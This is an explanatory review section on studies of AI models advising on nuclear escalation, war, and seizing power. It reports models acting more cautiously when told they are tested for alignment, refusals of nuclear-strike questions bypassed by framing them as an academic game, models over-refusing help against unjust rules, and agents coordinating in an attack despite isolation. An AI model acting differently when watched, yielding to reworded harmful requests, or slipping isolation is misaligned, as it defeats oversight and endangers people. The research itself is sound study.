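A game with many turns is slow to repeat, so *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models recommended what a particular country should do. Jensen and colleagues changed the country, added sentences and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

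In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear option. Almost all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers.

This seems to contradict Payne's 95 percent, but the two figures count different things. Payne counts a game if either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which means about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

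1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47.

A model that almost never recommends nuclear use could therefore still lead to it in nearly half of all long crises. For that share to reach 95 percent, the model would have to recommend nuclear use in about 9 percent of its decisions. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of the games, in which each side reacted to the other's escalation and lost territory if it retreated.

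The answers also varied between runs, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the model was advising North Korea and 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate of nuclear answers by at most about 8 percentage points. Part of the gap between countries may be sensible, since they have different nuclear doctrines.

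A model that was aggressive in one area wasn't necessarily aggressive in another. Nearly every answer advised countries against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini rejected arms control agreements about 70 percent of the time. The fixed answer options may have exaggerated how opposed they were. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the options on a sample of questions, every arms control answer that did so proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The benchmark also has no answers from human experts, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

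### How wording changes a test

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average willingness to start the war was 20.7. Chupilkin then added one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", and the average fell to 7.3, with all 20 models becoming less willing.

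The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the chance of success had less effect, not because civilian deaths clearly had more.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. But a defence ministry that mentioned safety in its tests could buy a model that was much more likely to recommend war in ordinary use than in those tests. The same problem affects every experiment of this kind, since a model may respond differently to an obvious game than to a real crisis.

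Rewording a request can also get around a refusal. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A refusal that depends on the language or the setting gives little protection against misuse, because the person giving the orders also chooses how to word them.

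### The same crisis with human players

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people, which the nuclear studies did not do. They gave the same crisis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and to 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or research. The people played in 48 teams, each advising the US president as small Chinese militia vessels gathered near an American carrier group by the Taiwan Strait.

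The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In this scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of what the teams had advised.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from people on 16 of them, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. By this measure, the later models were less like people. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire until fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

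This result is milder than Payne's, partly because the game had no nuclear options. It also doesn't fit well with Rivera and colleagues' view that people in similar games are usually more cautious than their models were. Lamparth and colleagues mention older research in which nuclear use increased when the US military replaced human players with computer models, though those programs had little in common with language models.

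The models were bad at imitating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues had them write discussions between team members, and describe a "farcical harmony" in the results. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A headquarters that replaced some of its staff with simulated advisers could lose the person who would have objected.

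An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is relevant to step 4, in which leaders give AI the authority to act. They told some human teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. Neither this nor the training of the weapon's crew had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result raises the possibility that experts decide how much authority to give a weapon without paying much attention to how well it works.

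None of these games let players nationalise an AI company or put a country's AI systems under one headquarters. They therefore provide some evidence about how leaders and models might behave once armed forces have the technology, but almost none about whether a government would take it over.

### Surveys of how people respond to AI

A model's advice does harm only if somebody accepts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies that acceptance with a survey experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target in an imaginary situation, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The study compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done a similar task.

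Comparing the two kinds of help can separate automation bias (trusting a machine too much) from algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). The school strike in Minab suggests how deadly automation bias can be. Algorithm aversion can also do harm, because a correct warning is useless if officers ignore it. Cadets answering a survey are not under pressure from a commander to produce hundreds of targets by morning, so such an experiment can show whether future officers tend to trust machines too much or too little, but not how often they would approve a bad target.

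Payne cites 2025 survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system stands behind it, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry it out. Leaders who accept this have a reason besides speed to give AI more authority. This motive would differ from the one behind Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret and so could not use as a threat.

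Payne's games, by contrast, suggest that believable threats don't keep the peace. When Claude played against itself, both sides had high credibility, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. People and models may respond to threats differently. If so, a leader who relied on surveys of people could badly misjudge a rival who took advice from AI.

### Requests for help in taking power

Forethought fears that obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can now stop a coup. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested how readily 24 current models help people gain power, half of them from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Their 576 basic requests came in three kinds:

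- The user gains power and nobody loses any. The models refused 3.1 percent of these requests.
- Somebody else loses power and the user gains none. They refused 14.5 percent.
- The user takes power from somebody else. They refused 23.6 percent.

The refusal rates of all 24 models followed this order. The models also refused more often when more people stood to lose power, rejecting 13.8 percent of attempts to take it from one individual and 41.3 percent of attempts to take it from a whole society. The increase is encouraging, but the models still helped with most of the attempts against a whole society.

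The user's existing position made no detectable difference within any one kind of request. A model that ignores the user's position could miss an important warning sign, because someone who already commands an army is far more likely to succeed in a coup than a newcomer.

These figures don't measure how likely a model is to help with a coup. The requests named no method, so no model had to decide whether to obey an illegal order, and many were about ordinary settings such as offices and markets. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, sent each request only once, and counted partial help as help. The models also refused 20.3 percent of a separate set of sensitive requests unrelated to power, so some of the refusals may reflect general caution.

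The differences between models may matter more than the average refusal rate, because a plotter who can choose among suppliers needs only one model that will help. The most permissive model refused about 1 percent of all the requests, and the strictest about 35 percent. Armed forces may also use versions that refuse less than the public ones, as the disputed Pentagon document about OpenAI's models suggests.

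Most published safety tests use civilian requests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for military settings, where advice has to comply with the law. But no test of a public model can reveal everything about who controls it. *The Dictatorship Eval*, an essay about building such tests, points out that the head of an AI company might be able to change the company's model at will, which would give that person great power that nobody could detect by talking to the public version. The essay also warns that a model may refuse an openly authoritarian request but comply with a cleverer one.

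A model's refusal to help people break rules protects a country only while the right people make the rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including deeply unjust rules and those of an illegitimate authority. After a coup, such a model might help the new government by turning away citizens who wanted to evade its orders.

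### Whether groups of agents obey

PowerBench also tested requests from users who said they were AI agents. The models refused these more often than the same requests from people, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for power grabs. This might make it slightly harder for an agent that had escaped control to recruit others.

But agents can work together without asking each other for power. The evaluation group METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the test should have isolated them from one another.
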